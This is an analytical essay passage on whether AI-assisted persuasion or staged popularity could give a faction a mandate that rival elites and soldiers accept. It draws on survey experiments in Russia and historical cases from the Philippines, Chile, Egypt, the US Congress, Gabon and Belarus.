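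American campaigns have adopted AI quickly. In the 2026 midterms they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by Poynter that Nieman Lab reported in November 2026. This spending isn't evidence that the ads worked, since campaigns may have used AI simply because it makes videos cheaply. Ads are also one-way messages that viewers can ignore. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, consider it realistic that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

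### Does looking popular make a leader popular?

Persuasion might also work indirectly. If people like a leader more because they believe others like him, a faction could use fake supporters to win real ones. In four surveys that Buckley and colleagues ran in Russia between November 2020 and September 2021, this effect appeared in only one direction.

At the time of this framing experiment, around two-thirds of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin. That was a clear majority, but well below the 80 percent or more he had for several years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so his rating could truthfully be described as either strong or reduced. One group of respondents read that a strong and stable majority supported Putin, a second read that his rating was lower than in recent years, and a third read neither. All three then said whether they supported him. The unflattering description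 reduced support by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the survey, while the flattering one made no measurable difference.

Some of this fall might reflect less preference falsification rather than a change of heart, since a Russian who privately disliked Putin might have felt safer admitting it after reading that others did too. To check for this, Buckley and colleagues added a list experiment to their largest survey. They showed respondents a list of foreign political figures and asked only how many of them they supported. Other respondents saw the same list with the president of Russia added. Nobody had to reveal an opinion of him, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of his support:

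| Description of Putin's rating | Average without Putin on the list | Average with Putin on the list | Implied support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.56 | 56% |
| Unflattering | 1.01 | 1.45 | 44% |

The 12-point fall is close to the 11-point fall in the same survey when people answered directly, so Buckley and colleagues conclude that people really had changed their minds. But list experiments are imprecise, and the true fall could have been between about 4 and 20 points, so preference falsification may still explain part of the change.

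It is less clear why the flattering description did nothing. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it told most Russians what they already believed, or that people pay more attention to bad news. The first explanation isn't entirely convincing, because in a December 2021 poll only about 42 percent of Russians thought that a majority supported the president. A little-known faction might benefit more from looking popular than Putin did, since voters would know less about it. But these results suggest that false evidence of popularity would win an established leader few new supporters. A rival could do more damage with false evidence that the leader is losing support.

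Apparent popularity can also lead people to pretend to support a leader. In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?* (2021), the political scientist Henry Hale studied the surge in Putin's ratings after the annexation of Crimea, using a list experiment and a survey that had questioned the same Russians before and after the annexation. He concluded that about three-quarters of those who rallied to Putin were pretending to at least some degree. As more people praised the president, others came to think that praise was expected of them and joined in.

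Some of these people may only have exaggerated an approval they did feel, so dissembling to some degree doesn't show that they secretly opposed Putin. Hale's figure also applies only to the new supporters, and Buckley and colleagues cite evidence that most of Putin's support was sincere. But a faction that creates an impression of unanimous support could get many people to declare loyalty without convincing them. Those declarations might still impress its rivals. They could disappear very quickly if the faction's popularity seemed to slip, because each person who stopped pretending would make it easier for the next to stop.

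### Is induced support genuine?

Even if a faction persuades people and they really would vote and march for it, its rivals may still say that it has no true mandate because its supporters are repeating what a machine taught them.

The political theorist Lisa Disch would find that objection too simple. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she argues that citizens don't come to politics with finished preferences for leaders to follow or corrupt. Leaders help form those preferences, and often the groups that hold them. People who pay taxes, for example, may not think of themselves as "taxpayers" with a common cause until a politician addresses them that way. Schumpeter drew pessimistic conclusions from a similar observation, but Disch thinks democracy can work this way. She judges a political system by its "reflexivity", which is roughly how well it encourages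 people to question and contest the claims leaders make on their behalf.

Other theorists judge the influence itself. Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), distinguishes education, which uses arguments on the merits and serves people's interests, from manipulation, which does not. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions, which typically exploits their weaknesses. We treat consent similarly elsewhere. If a patient agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about the risks, we wouldn't call the consent valid, even though no one forced the patient to sign the form.

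Mansbridge's test requires someone to decide what citizens' interests are. A ruling faction would want to make that decision, because it could then declare that everyone who supports its rivals has been manipulated and has no say. Disch's approach avoids this problem because it depends on whether people can argue back, but it works less well when the argument takes place in private. Opponents can answer a televised speech and journalists can check it, but neither can respond to a million separate conversations they never see, in which each listener may have heard a different false claim.

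Covert influence is the clearest case of manipulation on these accounts, but so far it is the weakest form of AI persuasion. The chatbot that hid its purpose for eight weeks barely changed anyone's mind. The most persuasive models produced open, lengthy arguments with many factual claims, much as a good campaigner would. If a faction persuaded people this way and its rivals could do the same, the resulting support would be hard to call less genuine than what politicians usually have.

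The claims would have to be true, though, and many were not. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in the most persuasive configurations, about 30 percent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly, and a more careful model might persuade just as well. But a citizen who supports emergency rule because an AI invented a crime wave has decided on false grounds, whether or not anyone meant to deceive him. If he would withdraw his support on learning the truth, his part of the mandate is defective, and a faction that keeps the truth from him can't fix that by pointing to his vote.

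## Have rival elites accepted staged mandates before?

A faction needs its rivals only to give way to its mandate, whether or not they agree that it is valid. Judges, generals and politicians had to decide whether to give way to doubtful mandates long before anyone could use AI to stage one. In the Philippines in 1973, Chile in 1978 and Egypt in 2013, a leader claimed much more popular backing than he could prove. Many of the people in his way had good reason to doubt him, but most of them gave way. All three leaders also commanded soldiers, so it is hard to tell whether their rivals yielded to the claim or to the force behind it.

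### Marcos and his judges

Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in September 1972, with little more than a year left in his second and last term. Two months later, a constitutional convention approved a draft that would let him stay in power. The 1935 constitution required voters to approve any change, so Marcos called a plebiscite for January 1973. He allowed a public debate on the draft, then cut it short and postponed the vote.

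Marcos consulted "citizens' assemblies", neighborhood meetings open to everyone aged 15 or over, although the 1935 constitution allowed only literate citizens aged 21 or over to vote. People at the meetings generally voted by raising their hands in front of local officials, while the army was holding several of Marcos's best-known opponents.

Marcos announced on 17 January that 14,976,561 people had voted for the new constitution and 743,869 against it, a majority of 95 percent. According to his proclamation, 14,298,814 had also said that a plebiscite was unnecessary. The Supreme Court was hearing a case about the ratification that morning, and the secretary of justice brought the chief justice a copy of the proclamation during the hearing. Primitivo Mijares, a journalist and former Marcos propagandist, told a US congressional subcommittee in 1975 that Marcos's men had made up the results.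 The judges didn't have his testimony, but they knew how the assemblies had voted.

Marcos's opponents, including several senators, asked the court to stop the government from carrying out the new constitution. In the Philippine Supreme Court's *Josue Javellana v. Executive Secretary* (1973), the ten justices voted separately on each of the main questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
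| Had the voters validly ratified the constitution? | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Had the people accepted it anyway? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Should the court dismiss the challenges? | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Justices Querube Makalintal and Fred Ruiz Castro decided the outcome. Both thought the ratification was invalid and said that under martial law they could not know whether the people had accepted the constitution. They still voted to dismiss the challenges, because they thought the question depended on considerations "other than judicial". The court concluded that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating the constitution as in force.

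The claim of 15 million votes did not convince most of the court. Makalintal and Castro yielded to force in the sense that Marcos commanded the army, was already governing under the new constitution, and could have ignored a ruling against him. But the assemblies helped Marcos by giving them a way to yield without saying that a president could rewrite the constitution by decree. The judges could instead treat the people's acceptance as a fact that a court was unable to establish.

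Justice Antonio Barredo went further and concluded that the people had ratified the new constitution in a political sense, if not in the usual legal one. He thought the assemblies fell short of what the 1935 constitution required. But nobody had a rival count to show him, and he thought that as a judge he couldn't deny that people had voted and that most had voted in favor.

Marcos's new constitution abolished Congress but promised its members, including his rivals, seats in an interim assembly if they signed up within 30 days. Most of them did, but Marcos never convened the assembly. He stayed in power as long as the army supported him. In 1986 he again had an official victory that few people believed, but this time part of the army rebelled and he fell.

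### Pinochet and the junta

Augusto Pinochet's rivals in Chile commanded armed forces of their own. The junta, which had ruled since the 1973 coup, consisted of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police, and it could pass laws only by unanimous vote. Pinochet, who commanded the army, was also president and kept gathering power in that office. General Gustavo Leigh of the air force was his most persistent opponent in the junta.

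In December 1977 the United Nations General Assembly condemned Chile's human rights record. Pinochet responded by calling a national consultation for 4 January 1978. The ballot asked voters to support "President Pinochet" against international aggression and to affirm his government's right to lead the creation of new institutions. The ballot named him and not the junta, so a large "yes" vote would strengthen him against his colleagues as well as foreign critics. A Chilean flag marked the "yes" option and a black flag marked "no". The regime had dissolved the political parties and destroyed the electoral register, so nobody independent could check who had voted.

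Leigh and Admiral José Toribio Merino, the head of the navy, objected. Pinochet went ahead by presidential decree, without the junta's unanimous consent. The comptroller general, whose office had to certify that decrees were legal, refused to approve this one. Pinochet replaced him with the minister of labor, who approved it. The official result was 75 percent in favor and 20 percent against.

Andrés Zaldívar, a leading Christian Democrat, recalls that Pinochet refused beforehand to let anyone call the consultation a plebiscite. Pinochet still treated the result as giving him authority, and announced there would be no more elections for ten years.

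Leigh did not accept this. In July 1978 he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July, Pinochet and the two other members of the junta removed him, while army units took up positions around air force bases. The official reason was that he had repeatedly departed from the principles of the 1973 coup, with no mention of defying the voters. Most of the air force's generals also resigned or lost their posts, and Fernando Matthei, who had been well down in seniority, took command.

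Leigh yielded to force, but Merino's behavior is harder to explain. He opposed the consultation in December but sided with Pinochet in July. The vote may have convinced him that Pinochet would win, or he may have wanted to avoid splitting the armed forces when war with Argentina looked possible. The consultation could have influenced him even if he didn't believe the result. Pinochet had held a national vote against the wishes of half the junta and dismissed the official who tried to stop it. Simpser would expect an ambitious officer to learn more from those actions than from the 75 percent result.

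Pinochet was still constrained by his fellow commanders after the consultation. Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that the regime was bound by its own constitution, and that this was possible because several commanders shared power. They negotiated the 1980 constitution among themselves before the public voted on it. Zaldívar points out that voters in that plebiscite had to give a single yes or no to three things: the permanent text, the transitional rules for the next eight or nine years, and Pinochet's continuation as head of state.

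The same constitution required another plebiscite in 1988 on whether Pinochet should stay for eight more years. The opposition could now campaign and run its own count. Pinochet lost, and before the government admitted it, Matthei, who had replaced Leigh, told reporters that the "no" side had won. The commanders had let a mandate they distrusted stand in 1978, but that night they refused to give Pinochet emergency powers to override a real defeat.

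### Morsi's opponents and the army

In Egypt, the faction that claimed a mandate had substantial real support. Mohamed Morsi, of the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood, won the presidency in June 2012 with 51.73 percent of the vote. He was the first freely elected president in Egypt's history, but within a year he had lost much of his public support. In April 2013 young activists launched Tamarod, meaning "rebellion", a petition calling for his resignation and early presidential elections.

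Grimm (2022) explains in *Contested Legitimacies* that the campaign wanted 15 million signatures because Morsi had won about 13 million votes. By June it claimed to have 22 million, but no independent body ever checked the signatures.

Polls cast doubt on the claim of 22 million signatures. In late May, according to Grimm, about 40 percent of Egyptians had never heard of Tamarod, and only half of those who had were willing to sign. That is about 30 percent overall, so about 15 million of Egypt's roughly 51 million registered voters might have signed at that point. The campaign still had a month to win people over, but 22 million signatures would have required 43 percent of all voters. Its organizers probably exaggerated the total, though Tamarod could plausibly have found more people willing to sign than had voted for Morsi.

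Other evidence suggests that the discontent was real. *Popular Mobilization and Egypt's Counterrevolution* (Clarke 2025) catalogs about 7,500 protests and similar events reported in an Egyptian newspaper during the 18 months before the coup. Many concerned wages, the economy or failing infrastructure rather than national politics. The earliest and most persistent protests against Morsi took place where people had long been protesting about these issues. Protests later spread to areas with many supporters of Hosni Mubarak, the dictator Egyptians had overthrown in 2011. If old-regime networks had invented the movement, we would expect it to have started in those areas.

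*Popular Politics in Egypt* (Williamson 2021) reviews surveys with similar findings. The share of Egyptians who strongly supported the army's right to intervene in politics rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2011 and 2014. Part of that rise may have come after the coup, when it was dangerous to say otherwise. But other research Williamson cites found that support for democracy was already falling by 2013, as the economy and personal security got worse. It also fell among Egyptians who opposed political Islam, after the Brotherhood did well in free elections.

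Morsi's enemies may have made some of these conditions worse. The Carnegie Endowment cites reporting in *The New York Times* that the army and Mubarak's supporters may have created the fuel shortage that helped bring Morsi down, and may have kept police off the streets while crime was rising. If so, part of the discontent was induced support. The people waiting in line for gasoline were still angry, but they might have blamed someone else if they had known what caused the shortage.

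### Counting the crowd

Tamarod called its supporters onto the streets on 30 June 2013, the anniversary of Morsi's inauguration. The crowds were huge, but estimates of their size differ by a factor of about thirty:

| Source of the estimate | People protesting nationwide |
|---|---|
| Tamarod's spokesmen | 33 million |
| Unnamed military source, speaking to Reuters | 14 million |
| Calculation cited by Grimm | At most 3 million |
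| Ketchley | A little over 1 million |

In the introduction to *Egypt in a Time of Revolution*, the sociologist Neil Ketchley (2017) recalls that a retired Egyptian general repeated the figure of 33 million on CNN during the protests. Ketchley's own estimate, published in *The Washington Post* in July 2017, was a little over one million. He studies Egyptian protests using a catalog of 8,454 events, drawn mainly from four national newspapers with different political loyalties. He also thinks other scholars have greatly overestimated the crowds that brought down Mubarak, so his skepticism isn't limited to Morsi's opponents.

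Arithmetic rules out the largest crowd estimates. In the BBC's *Counting crowds* (2013), its Cairo correspondent says that about half a million people can fit into Tahrir Square, the main protest site. Thirty-three million people would have filled it 66 times. The BBC also notes that a fifth of Egypt's 80 million people were under ten, so more than half of everyone else would have had to turn out. Its staff could trace the widely reported figure of 17 million only to unnamed "experts". The interior ministry denied giving any estimate.

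The correspondent suggested a reason for the exaggeration. Morsi had won an election and his opponents had not, so the only justification for removing him was that the people had changed their minds. One million protesters might have looked too few to show this against the 13 million votes he had received, but 33 million would be conclusive.

Today AI could generate 22 million signatures, or aerial footage of a crowd that wasn't there. But the reporters who doubted the numbers had seen for themselves that a great many people came, and a faction with no supporters would have had no such crowd to exaggerate.

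### Help from the state and the Emirates

The army and police helped produce the crowd that the army then cited. Grimm reports that interior ministry officials and police officers collected signatures for Tamarod and joined its protests. An organizer in Alexandria told him that the local police helped print the forms and protected marches from Morsi's supporters. On 30 June, uniformed officers led a march from their club to Tahrir Square. The army took a film director up in a helicopter to record the crowds for television, and its planes drew hearts in the sky above the square.

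Ketchley concludes that the security forces first facilitated the protests and then co-opted them, even dictating their locations and targets. Scholars disagree about how early this began. Grimm notes that some describe Tamarod as a creation of the "deep state", meaning the security services and officials who had served Mubarak. Others say there is little reliable evidence of systematic military support, as opposed to help from sympathetic individuals. Several former Tamarod members, including a founder, have described close coordination with officers, but they had fallen out with their colleagues by then and may have had their own reasons for saying so.

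The Carnegie Endowment reports that wealthy Egyptian establishment figures, who were allied with the army and had once been close to Mubarak, also helped fund Tamarod.

Part of the evidence that the United Arab Emirates also paid is a leaked recording that a television channel sympathetic to the Brotherhood broadcast in early 2015. In it, a man said to be General Abbas Kamel, who ran defense minister Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's office, asks a colleague for 200,000 Egyptian pounds from the money the Emirates had transferred to Tamarod's account.

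No public test has settled whether the recording is authentic. A British forensic firm, J.P. French Associates, examined a different recording from the same series of leaks for the Brotherhood's lawyers. It found moderately strong evidence that one speaker was the general the lawyers had named, and no sign of editing. That finding makes the series more credible but doesn't authenticate the conversation about Tamarod's money. Egyptian officials dismissed the leaks as fabrications.

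A 2018 essay in *The New York Times*, preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, offers some support. It reports that American officials later concluded that the Emirates had covertly funded protests against Morsi, but it doesn't give an amount. The sum in the recording was worth about $30,000, or three cents each for a million protesters. That could have paid for printing and offices but not for a crowd, though the account may have held much more.

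### Who gave way in Egypt

Ten of Morsi's ministers resigned on 30 June. The next day the armed forces gave him 48 hours to meet the people's demands, and on 3 July they removed and detained him. Morsi never accepted that the crowds outweighed his votes, and he insisted to the end that the constitution and his election made him the legitimate president.

Most of the non-Islamist politicians accepted the coup. Mohamed ElBaradei, the best-known liberal among them, became vice president and told CNN that Morsi's removal was a "recall", not a coup. These politicians can hardly have believed that 33 million people had marched, but they had other reasons to accept the coup. They had wanted Morsi gone for months, the crowds were large by any count, and elections had not worked for them. Williamson cites research suggesting that the Islamists' victories had encouraged their opponents to look for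 other ways to gain power.

The BBC published its doubts about the claim of 33 million protesters within weeks, and no prominent supporter of Egypt's coup changed sides because of them. This suggests that the exact figure didn't matter much to these politicians. But the evidence is limited, because Egypt's main news outlets had repeated the claim, and a skeptical article in English did not expose it to the Egyptian public.

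The crowds also got something different from the early elections that Tamarod's petition demanded. MERIP's *Egypt in Year Three* (2013) observes that the protesters' only unifying slogan was "get out", and that they had no agreed program and no organization for the period after Morsi. It describes the protest as effectively an open invitation to the army. A crowd can show that people reject a ruler, but it can't easily show whom they would accept instead, so the best-organized faction can claim the mandate.

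### A mandate on request

Three weeks after the coup, Sisi asked for a mandate of his own. Tens of thousands of Morsi's supporters were camping in two squares in greater Cairo. In a televised speech on 24 July, Sisi called on Egyptians to fill the streets two days later to authorize him to confront "violence and terrorism".

Sisi's call for rallies mattered mainly because it made everyone else take a position in public. He already had the army, the police and a friendly government, so he could have cleared the squares without a crowd. Grimm reports that the interim president's spokesman welcomed the speech within hours. State television and all six major private satellite channels put up banners against terrorism. Tamarod endorsed the call, and the main alliance of non-Islamist parties urged the government to break up the camps. Apart from Morsi's supporters, only one Islamist party and one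 youth movement boycotted the rallies. By the time hundreds of thousands of people came out on 26 July, any doubters in the elite could see how few allies they would have.

There was no ballot, so people who opposed a crackdown couldn't vote against it. They could stay at home, where nobody would count them, or go to one of the camps that the police were about to attack. The turnout showed that many Egyptians supported Sisi, but not whether they were a majority.

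The government nonetheless used it as authorization. That night police moved against the larger camp, at Rabaa al-Adawiya, and over 100 people died. On 31 July the cabinet told the interior minister to end the sit-ins, citing the mandate the people had given the state. On 14 August the security forces cleared both camps, and Grimm puts the death toll around Rabaa alone at 969 or more. ElBaradei resigned that day in protest at the violence. He had helped make the coup look liberal, but he had no soldiers and little public support left, and his departure changed nothing. Sisi became president the following year.

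### Mandates in the US Congress

Legislators in a democracy also give way to mandates they doubt, though they risk much less by doing so. After Ronald Reagan won the American presidency in 1980, Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, said the record showed no mandate. "But Congress thinks there was and it's reacting in that manner", he added. In May 1981, 63 House Democrats voted for Reagan's budget plan.

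*Electoral Mandates in American Politics* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2007) identifies three elections between the Second World War and the end of the twentieth century, in 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which Washington broadly agreed that the voters had sent a message. Members of Congress then departed from their usual voting patterns in the direction of the perceived message, though the researchers were skeptical that voters really send such messages.

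Within months, as the election receded and members learned more about what their own voters wanted, they went back to voting as before. But the laws remained, and Grossback and colleagues find that these short bursts of activity produced some of the most important policy changes of the period.

They also find that the belief in a mandate came from sweeping election results, not merely from politicians' claims. When members of Congress have just seen colleagues lose seats that had looked safe, they have evidence that is very hard to forge. Without such evidence, claiming a mandate may achieve little. After winning reelection in 2004 with just under 51 percent of the vote, George W. Bush said he had earned political capital and intended to spend it. His plan to change Social Security never came to a vote in either chamber, although his party controlled both.

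The political scientist Patricia Conley has proposed another explanation, which gives the president a larger role. In her account, members of Congress go along with a claimed mandate when they think a popular president could turn voters against them. This is closer to what happened in Chile and the Philippines, except that here the punishment is losing an election.

The most important difference is that a Democrat who voted with Reagan in May could oppose him in the fall, and many did. Marcos's judges and Sisi's liberal allies had no such chance, because once they gave way, the new ruler controlled the courts, the police and the next election. A staged mandate may therefore need to last only until its holder can prevent anyone from withdrawing their consent.

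### Who breaks ranks

Members of an elite consider more than a mandate when they decide whether to stay loyal. In *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) studied 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party and found that members were more likely to defect when they were unsure that the regime would keep giving them a share of the spoils, such as offices and access to public money. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, restricted access to spoils or lacked formal institutions that made its promises credible. Candidates with their own followings or business connections were the most likely to leave, because they could pursue a career without the party.

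These were politicians seeking office in fairly calm times, and a general in the middle of a coup stands to lose much more than a nomination. But the same considerations seem to have mattered in the earlier cases. Leigh could defy Pinochet for as long as he did because the air force backed him. Roberto Concepcion, the Philippine chief justice who voted against Marcos in 1973, was within months of retirement and had little to gain from him. The members of Congress who signed up for seats in Marcos's assembly were trying to keep a share of power, whatever they thought of the show of hands.

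Reuter and Szakonyi's findings also suggest why a regime might prefer a manufactured mandate to a real one. To get a real one, softliners would make concessions that may calm the opposition, but every seat that goes to an outsider is one fewer for the regime's own members, who may then defect. A faction that invents supporters doesn't have to give them seats, so it could claim to have broadened its base without taking anything from the people it already depends on.

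The faction would still have to worry about members of the elite who have their own followings. A governor who can bring 50,000 people into the street knows from experience what real support looks like in his province. He is harder to fool than his colleagues, and he risks less by saying that the faction's supporters don't exist.

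## Would soldiers treat a staged mandate as binding?

The judges and politicians who gave way to doubtful mandates usually knew that the man claiming one had the support of soldiers. Soldiers have less to fear from such a claim, because nobody can enforce it without them. Officers pay attention to election results and crowds, but mostly as clues to what other officers and the public will do. They have overthrown presidents who won real elections and defended others whose victories few people believed.

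### What an officer weighs

An officer who receives an order from a disputed government has to guess whether other units will obey it, because a lone mutineer usually goes to prison. He also has to guess whether the public will resist, and whether he would have to shoot people to stop them. He has a salary, a pension and often subsidized housing to lose. He risks punishment from this government if he refuses and from the next one if he obeys. He may also care whether the government really won, regardless of how that affects his career.

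Most of this fits into the same kind of bet that local agents make when they decide whether to commit election fraud. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the government survives. If he obeys, he gains w when it survives and loses r when it falls. If he refuses, he loses c when it survives and gains b when it falls. Leaving his conscience aside, he should obey when

p × w − (1 − p) × r > (1 − p) × b − p × c, or equivalently p > (r + b) ÷ (r + b + w + c)

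Suppose that w is 10, c is 30, r is 15 and b is 5 for an officer whose orders are to guard a ministry. If his orders are to fire on a crowd, r rises to 60, because a new government would probably put him on trial. The government can also double his rewards and the penalty for refusing:

| Order | Chance of survival he needs to see before obeying | The same, with w and c doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Guard a ministry | 33% | 20% |
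| Fire on a crowd | 62% | 45% |

In this calculation, a staged mandate can change only p. A real crowd can also lower p, but it raises r as well, because troops may have to shoot their way through it. A forged crowd raises r only until the troops arrive and find the street empty.

Dictators try to keep officers unsure about one another. Woldense and Sudduth explain in *What Coups and Elections Have in Common* that rulers duplicate military branches and spy agencies so that each checks the others, and rotate officials before they can form close ties. An officer in such an army can't safely ask his colleagues what they intend to do, so he probably relies more on what he sees in public. If so, a televised landslide would help a ruler more if he has divided his forces than if his officers trust each other.

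Officers can also do nothing. Woldense and Sudduth point out that when a coup fails, sympathizers who took no part can stay hidden among their colleagues. Waiting is therefore fairly safe, and it helps whoever already controls the palace. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who had taken office in 2021 in the country's first transfer of power between elected presidents. *Automatic Rifles Versus Ballot Boxes* (Policy Center for the New South, 2023) reports that no army unit or police detachment tried to save him. His opponents had disputed his election, but he had a much better claim to a mandate than most rulers whose armies have stood by them.

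### What soldiers learn from elections

Authoritarian regimes are most likely to fall around the time of an election. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, studied 259 regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. Only about 10 percent of the years had an election for the chief executive, but 35 percent of the 199 regime breakdowns happened in those years. Regimes broke down in roughly 18 percent of election years and fewer than 4 percent of other years. After adjusting for income, economic growth, the size of the army and other factors, they estimated that the risk of breakdown was five times higher in an election year than five years later.

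These breakdowns include revolutions and lost elections as well as coups. A regime that is already failing may also call an election in desperation, so Knutsen and colleagues used the spread of elections from country to country to isolate elections that came from outside pressure. They still found a higher short-term risk of breakdown. They think elections help opponents of the regime coordinate and show officers how the public would react to a coup.

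An official election victory did not protect Guatemala's government from a coup in 1982. Its chosen candidate won the presidential election in March, opponents alleged fraud, and protests and violence followed. On 23 March officers removed the incumbent, Romeo Lucas García, to "restore order". The election may not have caused the coup, however, as Knutsen and colleagues note that Lucas García may already have angered the army by picking his own successor.

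Wig and Rød (2016) argue in *Cues to Coup Plotters* that vote shares and the opposition's reaction show regime insiders how likely a revolution is, and so how likely they are to lose their privileges. The insiders may then remove the ruler, either as a concession to the opposition or to repress it harder. Their statistical analysis of many elections supports the link between signs of electoral weakness and coups. Political Violence at a Glance's *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État* reports that an incumbent's defeat significantly raises the risk of a coup over the next six months.

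Officers who act on a ruler's poor election result aren't necessarily siding with the voters. Higashijima, in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* (2022), describes how Algeria's president allowed a fairly free parliamentary election in December 1991, expecting his party to stay dominant. An Islamist party won the first round, and the army canceled the election and forced the president out. The votes were real, and the result convinced the generals that they had to act before the winners took office.

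Rozenas and Zeigler, in *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019), found that whether strong election results deter coups depends on the electoral rules. Under plurality rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins outright, the winner's vote share did not predict coup attempts. Under other rules, incumbents who had won larger vote shares faced fewer attempts.

They attribute the difference to strategic voting. Suppose a president wins a plurality election with 45 percent, but a third of his voters prefer a small party and chose him only to keep out his main rival. He is the first choice of only 30 percent of voters, but an officer who sees the official result can't tell. Under rules that let people vote for their favorite without wasting their vote, the officer would have seen the 30 percent.

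Zeigler applied the argument to Myanmar in *Myanmar's Coup and Its Recent Elections* (The National Interest, 2021). Aung San Suu Kyi's party had won 83 percent of the available seats under plurality rules in November 2020, and the army seized power the following February. Zeigler suggested that the generals were counting on her support being too shallow to cause them serious trouble after a coup, and that they might be right. The coup set off mass strikes and then a civil war, so in this case the election result predicted resistance better than the generals apparently thought it would.

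A result known to be staged may protect a ruler even less than a plurality victory, since it contains less information about his support. Rozenas and Zeigler didn't test this, because they compared electoral rules rather than honest and dishonest counts. It might also protect him more, because blatant fraud may convince officers that he controls the state, as Simpser argued about officials in general. Zeigler writes that even elections with manipulation and fraud send signals to the military.

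The closest test of staged results comes from Higashijima, who analyzed 316 elections in 78 authoritarian countries. He first estimated how much fraud each regime needed, based on factors including its oil and gas income, party organization and the strength of the opposition. He then compared that estimate with the fraud observers reported. A ruler who used far less fraud than he needed had about a 35 percent chance of losing office through a coup or an opposition victory, compared with about 5 percent for one who used far more. The chance of protests rose from at most 3 percent when a ruler used far less fraud than he needed to about 43 percent when he used far more.

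Higashijima's estimates can't show how much fraud protects a ruler from his army, because he did not separate coups from election defeats. Many of the rulers who lost office lost it at the polls, where fraud helps by changing the result. The finding that cheating too much is safer than cheating too little may therefore not hold for a ruler worried about his officers.

He also checked whether a large margin of victory protected rulers less when there was more fraud, as it should if officers discount staged landslides. He found no statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that officers don't discount them, because few rulers lost office. Across all authoritarian elections between 1960 and 2010, about 7 percent did, and at that rate a sample of 316 elections would contain only about 22 cases.

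Cantú (2022), in a review of *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, notes that the book's theory depends on citizens and ruling elites being able to tell the honest part of an election result from the dishonest part. AI could make that harder for citizens, who have to rely on published figures. Senior officers have other sources of information, since they have their own intelligence services and their soldiers have families who voted.

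### The guard commander in Gabon

Ali Bongo became president of Gabon in 2009, following his father, who had ruled since 1967. On 26 August 2023, as the polls closed in his third election, the government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew. Early on 30 August, the election authority announced on state television that Bongo had won 64.27 percent of the vote. Within about an hour, officers appeared on television, annulled the election and dissolved the government. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, commanded the Republican Guard, which protected the president.

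The timing suggests that the officers had already prepared the coup and used the announcement as their cue. They had other reasons to want Bongo gone. He had suffered a stroke in 2018, and many in the elite resented the influence of his wife and eldest son, whom the new rulers arrested. The losing candidate, Albert Ondo Ossa, dismissed the coup as a "palace revolution".

Disbelief in the result can't fully explain the 2023 coup, because the army had defended an equally doubtful victory in 2016. That year the authorities declared Bongo the winner by fewer than 6,000 votes, after reporting turnout above 99 percent in his home province. Protesters set fire to part of the parliament building, and the security forces stormed his opponent's headquarters. The security forces kept Bongo in power then, but in 2023 the commander of his bodyguards wanted to be president himself.

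The doubtful result did make the coup easier for the public to accept. Crowds celebrated in the capital, Libreville, and nobody organized serious resistance. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, many of them supported by crowds in the streets. They argue that Africans want generals to remove bad leaders and then return to their barracks. Oligui stayed in power, and in April 2025 he officially won a presidential election with more than 90 percent of the vote.

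Officers can use suspected fraud as an excuse to take power even before results are announced. In Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, soldiers took power three days after a presidential election that both main candidates claimed to have won. *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* reports that the soldiers stopped the announcement of the results and said they were saving the country from a plot to manipulate the results. Some critics, including the former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who observed the election, suspected that the incumbent had arranged the coup to avoid defeat.

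AI would probably not have saved Bongo. He could already publish whatever result he liked, and Oligui did not need to guess the president's popularity from social media. But suspicion of AI had played a small part in an earlier coup attempt. After his stroke, Bongo gave a televised New Year's address in which he looked stiff and unnatural, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, a few junior officers seized the state radio station and said the address had increased their doubts about his fitness for office. The coup failed within hours because the rest of the army did not join. Later analyses found no good evidence that the video was forged, and Bongo returned to public life.

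### Why the police obeyed in Belarus

Alexander Lukashenko had ruled Belarus for 26 years when he claimed 80 percent of the vote in the presidential election of 9 August 2020. His main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, officially received about 10 percent. Volunteers collected photographs of hundreds of thousands of ballots and many polling-station records, which showed her doing far better. On several Sundays that August and September, crowds of 100,000 or more marched through Minsk.

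The security forces stayed loyal to Lukashenko. They detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days, many of whom later described beatings and torture. Some police officers resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. In Higashijima's terms, Lukashenko had used too much fraud, which led to protests but not a coup.

It is unknown whether Lukashenko's officers believed he had won 80 percent of the vote, but they had other reasons to obey. He gave medals to about 300 of them nine days after the vote. Officers who resigned lost their income and could owe the state money, so the opposition set up funds to help them. In late August Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had a police reserve ready to send to Belarus if the situation got out of control. That made Lukashenko more likely to stay in power, whatever the Belarusian public thought of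 him.

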